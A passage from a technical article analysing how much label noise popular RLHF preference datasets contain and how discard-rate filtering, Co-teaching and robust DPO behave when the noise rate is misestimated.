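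Other evidence suggests that 39% is too high an estimate of flipped preferences. Yeh and colleagues trained a model on HH-RLHF with DPO, and it predicted 72% of the test labels correctly. If no label is more likely to be wrong than right, the noise rate can't exceed a model's error rate on held-out labels, so at most 28% of the labels are flipped, apart from sampling error.

### The same method on four other datasets

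Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab on four more datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Entries | Flagged | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.4% |

The SHP figure is hard to read as a flip rate. If random errors had reversed 47.8% of the preferences, only 52 labels in 100 would favour the better response, even on a pair where all careful judges agree. It would take about 1,900 labels on that pair to establish with 95% confidence which response was better, compared with about six at a noise rate of 10%. A reward model would have almost nothing to learn from. But a classifier that had failed to learn SHP's labels would also flag about half of them,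 whether or not they were wrong.

The three low shares aren't flip rates either. In their experiments, Pan and colleagues labelled each response positive if its score was above the dataset's median. The scores were helpfulness from 0 to 4 for HelpSteer, GPT-4's overall score from 1 to 10 for UltraFeedback, and severity of harm from 0 to 3 for PKU-SafeRLHF. If the flagged shares come from the same labels, a flag means that a response's score looks too high or too low for its text, not that a judge preferred the wrong response. The share can also be low despite consistent errors, such as a bias towards long answers, because the classifier learns them too.

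Pan and colleagues interpret the range from 1.4% to 47.8% as a difference in noise, but label format may explain more of the gap than label quality does. All three low shares come from datasets with a score for each response, and the two high ones come from datasets of comparisons.

### Hölder-DPO's 25%

Fujisawa and colleagues trained Phi-2 on the HH-RLHF pairs without adding any flips. Their estimate of 25% was the highest for the three datasets they tested this way, and it is below the ceiling of 28%. Splitting didn't affect the figure because they worked with whole pairs.

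Close calls can still account for much of the estimate. In the earlier example, they produced an estimate of 16% at the same γ with no wrong labels. Fujisawa and colleagues read some of the pairs their method removed from HH-RLHF. In many, the prompt was one a model should refuse, but both responses supplied the information. The rankings of such pairs were inconsistent, but if both responses are equally bad, neither ranking is a flip.

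Fujisawa and colleagues note that their result fits earlier reports that more than 25% of the feedback in HH-RLHF is inconsistent. But inconsistent feedback includes close calls as well as mistakes.

Other evidence also suggests that HH-RLHF is harder to learn from than UltraFeedback. Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each. The model kept 79% of its peak accuracy on HH-RLHF and 93% on UltraFeedback. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF also became uncertain after fewer flips than most, which the researchers take as a possible sign of more noise in the original labels. But they saw the same uncertainty with LMSYS, a dataset of chatbot comparisons on which the Llama 2 model kept 95% of its peak accuracy. They also found that the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair tend to be much more alike than those in UltraFeedback,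 so pairs that are hard to judge could explain the difference between the two datasets.

### What eight reward models rejected

Yeh and colleagues chose eight high-scoring models from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. For each pair in HH-RLHF, they counted how many of the models scored the recorded winner above the loser.

| Models that agreed with the label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
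|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

The first two rows add up to the "over 25%" that Yeh and colleagues describe as unreliable. To find out what was wrong with these labels, they had three people judge 40 pairs from each row. Unlike the original raters, these three could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad.

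The researchers examined the cases in which no model agreed with the label and at least two of the three people also opposed it. They classed 64% of these cases as clear mistakes. In one, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, but the response labeled as better was about board games again. The remaining cases involved matters of taste, different standards, or responses that were both harmful or both wrong.

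The published percentages for this group fit only one count, 21 mistakes among 33 cases, so people confirmed mistakes in about half of the 40 sampled pairs. If that rate holds for all the labels that no model supported, the mistakes among them make up about 4% of HH-RLHF, or between 3% and 5% allowing for the small sample.

In harmlessness pairs with one to three supporting models, by contrast, the three people often judged both responses bad, for example because both gave usable advice on cheating in exams. The original raters had to pick one anyway, and there may have been no right choice. Yeh and colleagues therefore reverse only the labels that no model supported, about 7% of the total, rather than treating the whole 25.8% as errors. They remove the harmlessness pairs with one to three supporting models, about 8% of all pairs, and keep everything else. They released the result as HH-Clean.

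### Judging labels with models trained on similar labels

Yeh and colleagues used outside reward models because a model trained on HH-RLHF might learn the dataset's errors. But their appendix lists HH-RLHF among the training data of at least five of the eight models, so the check is partly circular. If the original raters favoured confident answers over correct ones, a reward model trained on their choices will also score confident answers higher, and its scores will agree with the wrong labels.

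Training on other data can cause the opposite problem. Six of the eight models were also trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. They may reject a sound label in HH-RLHF only because GPT-4's labels reflect different preferences from those of Anthropic's crowdworkers.

Using eight models doesn't remove these biases, because seven of them started from either Llama 3 or Mistral. If each model had chosen at random, all eight would have rejected the label on only 0.4% of pairs, so the 7.1% must reflect something they share, which could be a correct judgement or a common bias. The people who checked the sample confirmed a mistake only about half the time. On RewardBench's harder chat comparisons, the eight models were right in 51% to 77% of cases.

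Better results after cleaning may also be circular. A DPO model trained on HH-Clean predicted 83% of the labels in its test set, up from 72% for the original data. If the cleaning also covered the test set, the reward models had already reversed or removed many test labels that conflicted with their scores. The resulting labels would be easier for a similar model to predict, even if some of the changes were wrong.

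Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, audited five open DPO datasets with one reward model, FsfairX. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, FsfairX scored the response labelled as preferred higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Its scores contradicted the labels less often in the fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because faults such as syntax errors make the worse response easier to recognise. A brief comparison with a second reward model led to similar conclusions.

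Yeh and colleagues list UltraFeedback among FsfairX's training data, although Djuhera and colleagues call FsfairX independent. TuluDPO overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback, so in both datasets FsfairX was used to check some labels it had been trained on.

An independent judge also makes mistakes. If it rejects 25% of the labels but errs on 20% of pairs, the audit formula gives a noise rate of only 8%. FsfairX was right on 99% of RewardBench's ordinary chat comparisons but only 65% of the harder ones, so its error rate depends heavily on how close the pairs are. In HelpSteer, it often gave the two responses nearly equal scores, which suggests that many of the labels it contradicted were for close pairs.

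The estimate for UltraFeedback depends heavily on whether one counts entries or pairs. Cleanlab flagged 6% of its entries, while FsfairX contradicted 20% to 30% of its pairs. If GPT-4 scores two responses 8 and 7 when the second is better, the preference is wrong, but both scores may be on the correct side of the median, in which case Cleanlab would flag neither.

### Human labels that contradict a reward function

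In some robotics tasks, researchers can compare human preferences with a reward function that doesn't depend on labels. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, did this for two datasets in which people compared short stretches of movement by a simulated hand holding a pen. In one dataset, 60% of the preferences contradicted the reward function, and in the other, 55% did.

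If all these contradictions were flipped labels, more labels would oppose the intended behaviour than support it. A method that assumes most labels are right would then estimate 40% noise instead of 60%.

Yet some control programs trained on these labels scored well on the same reward function. The method of Yang and colleagues scored 70 and 89 on the two datasets, and DPPO, an earlier method, scored 76 and 75. A third method, LiRE, scored only 5 and 14. The people may have judged something that the reward function doesn't capture over a few moments of movement. The labels may also have mattered less than other training signals, since Yang and colleagues' settings for the pen tasks include a term for imitating the recorded movements.

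Yang and colleagues call the labels exceptionally noisy, which is correct if the reward function defines the intended judgement. But if the aim was to learn what people prefer, the contradictions may mean that the reward function is a poor standard.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues checked raters against their own earlier answers. In PluriHarms, one of their datasets, people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two wordings of essentially the same request, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls and 0 to another version of it.

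In PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This figure can't be used as a noise rate for preference data, because PluriHarms contains no preference pairs and a changed verdict doesn't show whether the old or the new one was right.

The result shows that inconsistent raters can shift a dataset in one direction. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, on average, than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency isn't symmetric noise. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly every prompt at 100 will look very consistent. Random answers, which would average 50, would also contribute to the gap if the consistent raters' mean is above 50.

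A similar test isn't possible on the most widely used preference datasets because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, they rarely record the same person judging the same response twice.

### Which figures can serve as a noise rate?

A developer can't use any of these figures directly as ε̂, but two results for HH-RLHF give rough limits. The DPO model's 28% error rate on test labels is an upper limit, provided that no label is more likely to be wrong than right. The mistakes that people confirmed among labels no reward model supported make up about 4% of the dataset, which is an approximate lower limit because other labels may also be wrong. For 160,800 pairs, the range is about 6,400 to 45,000 flips.

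Hölder-DPO's 25% is near the top of this range, as expected from a method that counts some close calls as noise. The crowdworker error rates of 34% to 37%, which we calculated earlier from disagreement with Anthropic's researchers, are above the ceiling, so close calls probably caused some of that disagreement too.

The audit of DPO datasets can provide a similar upper limit on the noise rate wherever the reward model hadn't trained on the labels. Yeh and colleagues don't list HelpSteer among FsfairX's training data, so FsfairX's contradictions of HelpSteer's labels would cap the noise rate at 30%, under the same condition. FsfairX may have memorised wrong labels in UltraFeedback, so its contradictions of that dataset's labels don't give a reliable limit.

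The share of a dataset that a detector flags has to be corrected for the detector's sensitivity and specificity, but Pan and colleagues don't report these for the original errors in any dataset. Their training method still uses Cleanlab's estimate as its discard rate. They used the method to train on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, but on HH-RLHF the same rule would discard 39% of the data, although probably at most 28% of the preferences are wrong.

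## What happens when too little or too much is discarded?

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 preference pairs and a noise rate of 20%, so 2,000 pairs have flipped labels and 8,000 are clean. With a perfect ranking, discarding 20% of the pairs removes every flipped pair and no clean ones. A developer who estimates the noise rate at 10% discards only 1,000 flipped pairs, and the other 1,000 make up 11.1% of the 9,000 pairs that remain. A developer who estimates it at 30% discards all the flipped pairs but also 1,000 clean ones, or 12.5% of the clean data.

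Both estimates are ten points off, but with a perfect ranking it is safer to guess too high than too low. Random flips multiply each preference probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2η, where η is the noise rate among the pairs in use. Detecting half the distance takes four times as many labels, so for weak preferences n noisy labels are worth about n(1 − 2η)² clean ones. By this rough measure, the whole dataset is worth 3,600 clean labels, compared with 5,400 after discarding 10% and 7,000 after discarding 30%.

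### When the ranking is imperfect

Real rankings rate some clean labels as more suspicious than some flips. The table compares a perfect ranking with two invented ones. In the good ranking, the most suspicious tenth of the pairs contains 800 flips, and the next three tenths contain 500, 300 and 150. In the poor ranking, the first four tenths contain 300, 260, 240 and 220. Each cell gives the noise rate among the remaining pairs, followed in brackets by the number of clean labels they are worth.

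| Discard rate | Perfect ranking | Good ranking | Poor ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% (3,600) | 20% (3,600) | 20% (3,600) |
| 10% | 11.1% (5,400) | 13.3% (4,800) | 18.9% (3,500) |
| 20% | 0% (8,000) | 8.8% (5,400) | 18.0% (3,300) |
| 30% | 0% (7,000) | 5.7% (5,500) | 17.1% (3,000) |
| 40% | 0% (6,000) | 4.2% (5,000) | 16.3% (2,700) |

With the good ranking, the best discard rate in the table is 30%, which is higher than the noise rate. Discarding 20% leaves 700 flips in the data. The next thousand pairs contain 300 of them, and removing those flips helps slightly more than losing the other 700 labels, which are clean, hurts.

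The general rule is that discarding a pair helps if the chance that its label is a flip exceeds

(1 + 2η)/4,

assuming that training gives every remaining pair the same weight. The threshold is 35% when the rest of the data has 20% noise and falls towards 25% as the data become clean. The best discard rate is therefore the share of pairs above this threshold. It equals ε if the ranking is perfect, but otherwise it can be higher or lower. In the poor ranking, even the most suspicious tenth has only 30% flips, so the developer should discard nothing, although a fifth of the labels are wrong.

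The same calculation shows when to reverse a label instead of discarding it. In nearly clean data, reversing is more useful when the label has more than about a 75% chance of having been flipped. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), which compares 13 methods of cleaning preference data, covers both reversing and discarding. Yeh and colleagues reversed the 7% of HH-RLHF labels that no reward model supported, but people confirmed a clear mistake in only about half of the sampled cases, so the rule would favour discarding those labels.

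A ranking can also get worse as training goes on. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) measured this on CIFAR-10 images with 40% instance-dependent noise. Early in training, flagging labels with high loss found 41% of the wrong labels, and 62% of the flagged labels were wrong. Late in training, this method found almost none, because the network had fitted the wrong labels too. A running count of the network's disagreements with each label still found 65% of the wrong labels at the last check, and 93% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

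### Co-teaching: more than the noise rate

The best-known test of different discard rates is in *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018), which trains two networks at once. In each small batch, each network picks the examples with the lowest losses, and the other network trains on them. This exchange is meant to stop a network from reinforcing its own mistakes. Training starts with all the examples, because networks learn clean patterns before they memorise wrong labels. The discard rate rises steadily over the first ten passes through the data, then stays constant.

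In their main experiments, Han and colleagues set this final value to the true noise rate, which they knew because they had added the noise themselves. They then tried other values on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Pair noise changes all the wrong labels for a digit to the same other digit, while symmetric noise spreads them over the other nine. Pair noise is more like the noise in preference data, where the only possible wrong label is the other response. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

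| Noise | 0.5 × true rate | 0.75 × | 1 × | 1.25 × | 1.5 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, 45% | 66.7% | 77.9% | 87.6% | 97.9% | 69.5% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 75.9% | 82.0% | 91.3% | 98.6% | 79.4% |
| Symmetric, 20% | 94.9% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 98.9% | 99.4% |

Discarding a share of the data equal to the true noise rate was never the best choice. With 45% pair noise, overestimating the rate by 25% raised accuracy by ten points, while underestimating it by 25% lowered accuracy by ten. With 20% symmetric noise, accuracy was still rising as the discarded share of each batch reached 30%.

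An imperfect ranking explains part of this, but discarding within batches would favour a higher discard rate even if the ranking were perfect. A batch of 128 examples from a dataset with 20% noise contains 26 wrong labels on average, but usually between 17 and 34. If a method always drops the worst 26 examples, some wrong labels remain in the batches that had more than 26, and about 1.6% of all remaining labels are wrong. Dropping 32 reduces this to about 0.2%.

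The collapse at 1.5 times the true rate must have had some cause besides the lack of training data that Han and colleagues blame. With 45% noise, the networks still had 19,500 images per pass. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, reached 91% accuracy on the same digits with only about 900 correctly labelled images. The accuracies of 69.5% and 79.4% are close to what a network would score if it recognised seven or eight of the ten digits almost perfectly and never learned the others, so the selection may have removed some digits entirely.

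### Extra discarding on a small dataset

Shen and Sanghavi use a simpler procedure that minimises a trimmed loss. They train a model, keep a fixed share of the examples with the lowest losses, retrain on those, and repeat. Their main theorem covers linear regression and requires the retained share to be smaller than the clean share, so d must be greater than ε. Under this and some other conditions, each round at least halves the distance between the estimated and true parameters, apart from an error due to ordinary measurement noise.

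The theorem requires d > ε because the wrong values can be arbitrary. If the developer keeps more examples than there are clean ones, some bad examples must remain, however good the ranking is, and one sufficiently extreme value can ruin a linear regression. A flipped preference can't be extreme like this, since it only swaps which response is preferred, so the theorem doesn't show that developers should always discard more than ε of a preference dataset.

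Their experiments show the harm from discarding too much. They trained a small network on 5% of MNIST, about 3,000 images, and systematically mislabeled some digits, much like pair noise. They then discarded 5, 10 or 15 percentage points more than the true noise rate. The table shows the test accuracy.

| Wrong labels | No filtering | 5 points extra | 10 points extra | 15 points extra | Clean labels only |
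|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.4% | 92.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 93.2% |
| 20% | 89.9% | 91.9% | 90.9% | 89.1% | 92.9% |
| 30% | 80.7% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 88.0% | 92.8% |
| 40% | 66.7% | 85.0% | 85.9% | 79.8% | 92.4% |

At 10% noise, discarding 20% of the data was worse than not filtering at all, but at 40% noise, even the most excessive filtering improved the result by 13 points. When the wrong labels were random instead of systematic, filtering did not help at noise rates of 10% and 30%, even when it discarded only five extra percentage points of the data. The network was already robust to most random errors, so the filter mainly removed useful images.

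Redundant data probably explain why extra discarding helped Co-teaching at 20% noise but hurt results on the small sample. Discarding 30% of the full MNIST set leaves 42,000 images, which include close substitutes for many of the discarded ones. A sample of 3,000 has fewer substitutes. Shen and Sanghavi reduced the dataset because MNIST has so many images that differences between methods nearly disappear. The two studies used different networks and selection methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of redundancy.

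A preference dataset may contain thousands of pairs in which a helpful answer beats an evasive one, but only a few about a particular programming language. A discard rate that does no harm to the common type, where many pairs are redundant, could remove most of the useful examples of the rare type.

### When extra discarding finds no more errors

Co-teaching's best discard rate can also be far below the noise rate. In *When the Small-Loss Trick is Not Enough*, Chelouche, Lachaize and colleagues (2024) adapted it to images with several labels each. They used 2,100 aerial photographs labelled with things such as types of vehicle or building, and reversed 20% of the labels in two ways. In the simple version, every label had the same chance of being reversed. In the complex version, they removed half the positive labels of each class and added the same number of false ones.

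With simple noise, the best discard rate tried was 1.5 times the noise rate, as in one of the MNIST tests. Discarding at that rate raised mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the right labels above the wrong ones, from 49% to 73%. With complex noise, the best rate tried was a quarter of the noise rate, or 5% of the labels, and it raised mean average precision only from 40% to 42%. Removing all the wrong labels and no others would have raised it to 78%, so discarding data could have worked well with a better ranking of which labels to discard.

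Chelouche and colleagues found the reason by checking the labels the filter kept. Under simple noise, the share of these labels that were correct rose to 98%. Under complex noise, it started at 80% before filtering and levelled off just below 85%, barely rising after the first 5% of discards. Further discarding therefore shrank the dataset without making it much cleaner.

They also tested co-teaching on about 249,000 images of sewer pipes, where the wrong labels came from inspectors. It scored 55.7%, slightly less than the 56.0% from training on all the images. They conclude that real errors may be closer to the complex noise than to random flips, though one dataset of sewer images is weak evidence about preference data.

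### What tests on preference data have found

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how much harm the remaining noise does. They used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter language model to summarise Reddit posts or continue helpful conversations. A larger reward model supplied the correct preferences, to which they added noise at rates from 5% to 50%. The same reward model then judged how often the trained model's responses beat those of the starting model.

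Ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise, but at 50% it made the model worse. The earlier formula may explain why the decline gets steeper. At noise rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 6,400, 3,600, 1,600 and 400 clean ones. Going from 10% to 20% noise removes a little under half of the information, while going from 30% to 40% removes three quarters.

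An estimate that is ten points too low should do limited harm in a dataset with 20% noise. Discarding 10% of the pairs with a perfect ranking would leave 11.1% noise, and Gao and colleagues found a fairly flat curve at that level. In a dataset with 45% noise, discarding even 10% of the pairs with a perfect ranking would reduce the noise to 39%, and each point of noise removed in that range brings a large gain.

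The researchers also tried filtering, but by the reward model's confidence in its own preference rather than by whether the label contradicted it. This removed close pairs, whether or not their labels were wrong. Keeping only pairs with a confidence above 0.8, which means a score gap of at least 1.4, removed more than half the data. It improved the win rate on both tasks when the noise fell mainly on close pairs, but didn't help with random flips, which were equally common at every level of confidence. Raising the threshold to 0.99 hurt results under every type of noise.

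These results don't show that the best discard rate for a dataset with 10% or 20% flips is above one half. In one of the noise types, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring response depends on the score gap, and the standard setting is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. Going by the settings Gao and colleagues list, a little over 20% of the summary labels and nearly 30% of the conversation labels would then favor the lower-scoring response. Gao and colleagues count all of these labels as noise, but the labels could equally be clean ones on close calls, in which case the true ε would be zero. The developers would also need the reward model that defines the correct answer, which nobody has outside a simulation.

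### A retained share that tracks the noise rate

Pan and colleagues come closest to testing the rule d = ε on reward models. Their method, SelectiveRM, works with single responses and uses optimal transport, as CleanRM does, but it matches the labelled responses to the current model's predictions. Matching a label that contradicts the predictions for similar responses incurs a large penalty.

Ordinary optimal transport has to match everything, including wrong labels. SelectiveRM matches only a share of each batch, 1 − d, which the developer sets in advance, and leaves out the part that fits worst. The reward model trains on the matched examples, which changes its predictions, and SelectiveRM then repeats the matching.

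The researchers flipped labels in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF and varied the share of examples they kept. The best share to keep fell as the noise rose, and they recommend setting it to about one minus the noise rate. Discarding examples also worked better than matching alone. The table gives R² on clean test data for four methods, of which only Co-teaching and SelectiveRM discard examples.

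| Dataset | No correction | Co-teaching | Matching everything | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.087 | 0.119 | 0.259 | 0.308 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.413 | 0.461 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.642 | 0.671 | 0.710 | 0.772 |

The earlier arithmetic predicts a best discard rate near ε when the ranking is very good, as it probably was in this experiment. The response features came from FsfairX, a reward model that Yeh and colleagues list as trained on UltraFeedback. Pan and colleagues treated the original labels as correct, so they know what share of labels they flipped but not the total share that were wrong. They acknowledge that the method could fail if wrong labels follow a consistent pattern, because such labels would easily match the predictions.

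Their theory doesn't determine how much to discard. It shows that the error on the retained examples is at most the sum of two terms, one for matching those examples and one for the noise they still contain. Discarding more examples can lower the matching term but never raise it, even if all the discarded labels are right. The bound doesn't cover the model's performance on the kinds of response that the method removed.

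Other recent tests on preference pairs give less evidence about the best discard rate. Djuhera and colleagues removed the pairs whose labels disagreed with FsfairX, which were 20% to 30% of most of their datasets. This improved Llama and Qwen models on almost all benchmarks, but they compared this cut only with keeping every pair. Cai and Li found that stricter filtering helped when more users were inattentive.

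*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) removes 5% or 10% of UltraFeedback pairs from each training update, either at random or by lowest reward margin, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the pairs mismatched. The random removal is a control that most such studies lack, and it separates the benefit of removing suspicious pairs from the effect of training on fewer pairs. But when 40% of the pairs are mismatched, even a 10% cut that removed only mismatched pairs would leave a third of the remaining pairs mismatched. The paper's own method, DTV, has no fixed discard rate. It compares the change that each pair would make to the model with the average change for all the pairs in the update.

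### What is lost besides sample size

A filter doesn't remove clean pairs at random, although the arithmetic so far has treated them all as equally valuable. Suppose 100 similar pairs have no flipped labels, and 70 labels favour one kind of response while 30 favour the other. A model that has learned this pattern gives all 30 minority labels a higher loss than the 70 majority ones. If the developer discards the 20 pairs with the highest loss, 70 majority labels and 10 minority labels remain. A reward model that fits the remaining labels exactly learns a score gap of 1.95 instead of 0.85. If the developer discards 30, no disagreement remains among these pairs.

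More data wouldn't correct this, because the same filter would remove the same side of every similar disagreement. When the minority labels come from people with a lasting preference, such as one for short answers, the filter removes those labels first. It can do so even when d is no higher than ε, if they look more suspicious than the labels that were actually flipped.

Hard pairs are at risk for a similar reason. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model orders wrongly, so the pairs with the highest losses would change the model most. Some have flipped labels and would damage the model, while others are clean pairs from which it has the most left to learn.

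The clearest evidence that selection can eliminate rare examples comes from medical images. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods for noisy labels, including Co-teaching, in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*. One dataset has about 7,000 training images of skin lesions in seven classes, one much larger than the others. The researchers gave 20% of the images wrong labels, with errors that depended on the image, and supplied Co-teaching with the noise rate.

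Co-teaching kept nearly all the clean images of the largest class. Early in training, it discarded every clean image from two of the smaller classes, and its accuracy on both was zero. Clean images in those classes had higher losses than most of the wrongly labelled images. DISC, a method that sets a separate threshold for each image instead of using the noise rate, discarded all the clean images of one class.

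Co-teaching finished training with 73% overall accuracy, compared with 80% for ordinary training on every label. Using the correct noise rate did not prevent the loss, because the ranking was wrong for particular classes. At 50% noise, Co-teaching did better than ordinary training, 66% against 55%, though accuracy still suffered on most of the smaller classes.

Rarity alone may not cause this failure. Ma and colleagues also took a nearly balanced set of tissue images and removed examples until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. With 20% noise, Co-teaching still scored 88%, against 83% for ordinary training. The classes most at risk are probably both rare and hard to distinguish from a common one.

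Preference pairs have no lesion classes, so applying this result to them is an inference. The closest equivalent is rare kinds of prompt. If the model has learned nothing about such a pair, it gives each response a probability of one half, and the loss is 0.69. With a learned gap of 3, a clean pair has a loss of 0.05 and a flipped one 3.05. Discarding the highest-loss pairs first would therefore remove the clearest flips, and then the rare pair would be among the first clean pairs removed. A rare pair is more likely to be discarded if it contradicts a common pattern. For example, in a dataset where longer answers usually win, a pair whose prompt asks for one word may look mislabelled when the short answer wins.

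The overall discard rate may not reveal such a loss. If 100 of 10,000 pairs concern one unusual kind of request, a filter can remove all of them while changing d by only one percentage point. Removing them makes the problem worse, because the model never learns that pattern and continues to give those pairs a high loss.

A developer could set a separate discard rate for each kind of pair. Chelouche and colleagues did this for classes of image label and got mixed results. Adding separate rates to Co-teaching raised precision from 40% to 42% on the aerial photographs but lowered it from 28% to 25% on a larger set of forest images. The rates helped on both datasets when the method could also correct labels. The developer would also have to estimate the noise in each kind of pair separately. If they split an audit of 400 pairs equally among ten kinds of prompt, an estimate of 20% noise for one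 kind has a margin of about 12 points either way.

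## Can training do without the noise rate?

Uniform noise, as noted earlier, only scales down each preference probability's distance from one half:

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

If ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so q and p lie on the same side of one half. With enough labels and a flexible enough model, ordinary training therefore orders each of these pairs correctly, even if the developer discards nothing and doesn't know ε.

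### What uniform noise still costs

The model gets the order right but underestimates the size of the preference. At 20% noise, score gaps of 1, 3 and 5 shrink to 0.57, 1.22 and 1.36, and no gap can exceed 1.39. This also weakens training on the scores. At the optimum of the RLHF objective with β = 1, a gap of 3 multiplies the odds of the better response by 20, while the shrunken gap of 1.22 multiplies them by only 3.4.

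Noise shrinks large gaps more than small ones, so it can reverse the order of two responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose A beats D by 3, B beats C by 1.4, and C beats D by 1.4, so A is better than B by 0.2. If judges compare only those three pairs, 20% noise shrinks A's lead over D to 1.22 and each gap of 1.4 to 0.76. B's lead over D is then 1.52, so the reward model ranks B above A.

Noise also raises the number of labels a model needs. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, bound the share of new pairs that a model misorders after a limited number of training steps. They model the training examples as two clusters of points on a sphere, one for each correct answer. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error stays close to zero until the noise rate ε is nearly one half. For looser clusters, the number of examples has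 to grow at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), where γ measures how tight the clusters are. The (1 − 2ε)² term matches the earlier rule that n noisy labels are worth about n(1 − 2ε)² clean ones.

Im and Li tested this by flipping up to half the labels in datasets of statements for or against a particular behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B stayed accurate at higher noise rates on "willingness to make acausal trades" than on "desire to remove safety precautions". The average representations of the two classes were 18.3 apart in the first dataset and 5.1 apart in the second. They suggest measuring this distance before deciding whether a dataset needs a noise-robust method. The distance also depends on the model. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it was 10.3 in the first dataset and 3.3 in the second.

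### When flips depend on the pair

With instance-dependent noise, the equation holds for each pair with its own flip probability ρ(x), so the model learns the right order only where ρ(x) is below one half. Some pairs can exceed one half even when the average is low. If judges flip 5% of the labels on nine tenths of the pairs and 70% on the rest, the noise rate is 11.5%, but the model learns the wrong order for that last tenth of the pairs.

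Im and Li expect their theorem to hold when flip probabilities vary between examples, with ε replaced by the average, because the total number of flips is still controlled. But controlling the total isn't enough if the flips all fall in the same region, such as pairs where the shorter response is better.

Even when every ρ(x) is below one half, the noise can change which preferences look strong. A gap of 3 with 40% flips looks like a gap of 0.37, while a gap of 1 with 5% flips looks like 0.89. A model that has to generalise from both pairs will give too much weight to whatever distinguishes the responses in the second pair.

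### Correcting the loss with the wrong rate

Loss correction keeps all the data and tries to restore the full gaps. Robust DPO, the method of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, replaces the loss on each recorded label with

[(1 − c) × loss on the recorded label − c × loss on the reversed label]/(1 − 2c),

where c is the assumed noise rate. To see what happens when c is wrong, let ℓ₊ be the ordinary DPO loss on the clean label and ℓ₋ the loss on its reverse. The recorded label is clean with probability 1 − ε, which gives [(1 − c)ℓ₊ − cℓ₋]/(1 − 2c). With probability ε it is flipped, and ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ change places. Averaging the two cases gives

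expected loss = [(1 − c − ε)ℓ₊ + (ε − c)ℓ₋]/(1 − 2c).

If c = ε, the second term vanishes and only the clean loss ℓ₊ remains. If c is too low, some weight stays on the reversed label, and the correction is incomplete. If c is too high, the weight on ℓ₋ turns negative. With c = 0.3 and ε = 0.2, the expected loss is

(0.5ℓ₊ − 0.1ℓ₋)/0.4 = 1.25ℓ₊ − 0.25ℓ₋.

Training then rewards the model without limit for making the reversed label less probable. Let g be the model's reward gap in favour of the clean label. Since ℓ₋ = ℓ₊ + g, the expected loss is ℓ₊ − 0.25g, which falls without bound as g grows. At g = 5, the gradient with respect to g has magnitude 0.257, compared with 0.007 under the correct rate.

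An error this large is easy to make. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that ε values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. A developer who assumed 0.2 when the true rate was 0.05 would get the same weights, 1.25 and −0.25.

Close calls limit the damage, because some clean labels then favour the other response. On a pair with observed probability q, robust DPO pushes the model's predicted probability towards

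(q − c)/(1 − 2c),

or towards 0 or 1 if this falls outside that range. The table shows the gap that the model learns when the true noise rate is 20%.

| Assumed rate c | True gap of 1 | True gap of 3 | Clean label certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary DPO) | 0.57 | 1.22 | 1.39 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| 20% (correct) | 1.00 | 3.00 | No limit |
| 30% | 1.71 | No limit | No limit |

Assuming a 10% noise rate brings every gap closer to the truth than ignoring the noise does. Assuming 30% exaggerates the gaps but still orders each pair correctly.

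The correction can't restore the information lost to flipped labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs on clean data, the same factor that Im and Li found for uncorrected training. The correction also adds c/(1 − 2c) to the pull of every recorded label, right or wrong, where c is the assumed noise rate. This is 0.33 at c = 0.2 and 2 at c = 0.4. The correct labels outweigh the wrong ones only on average, so a high assumed rate makes training more erratic.

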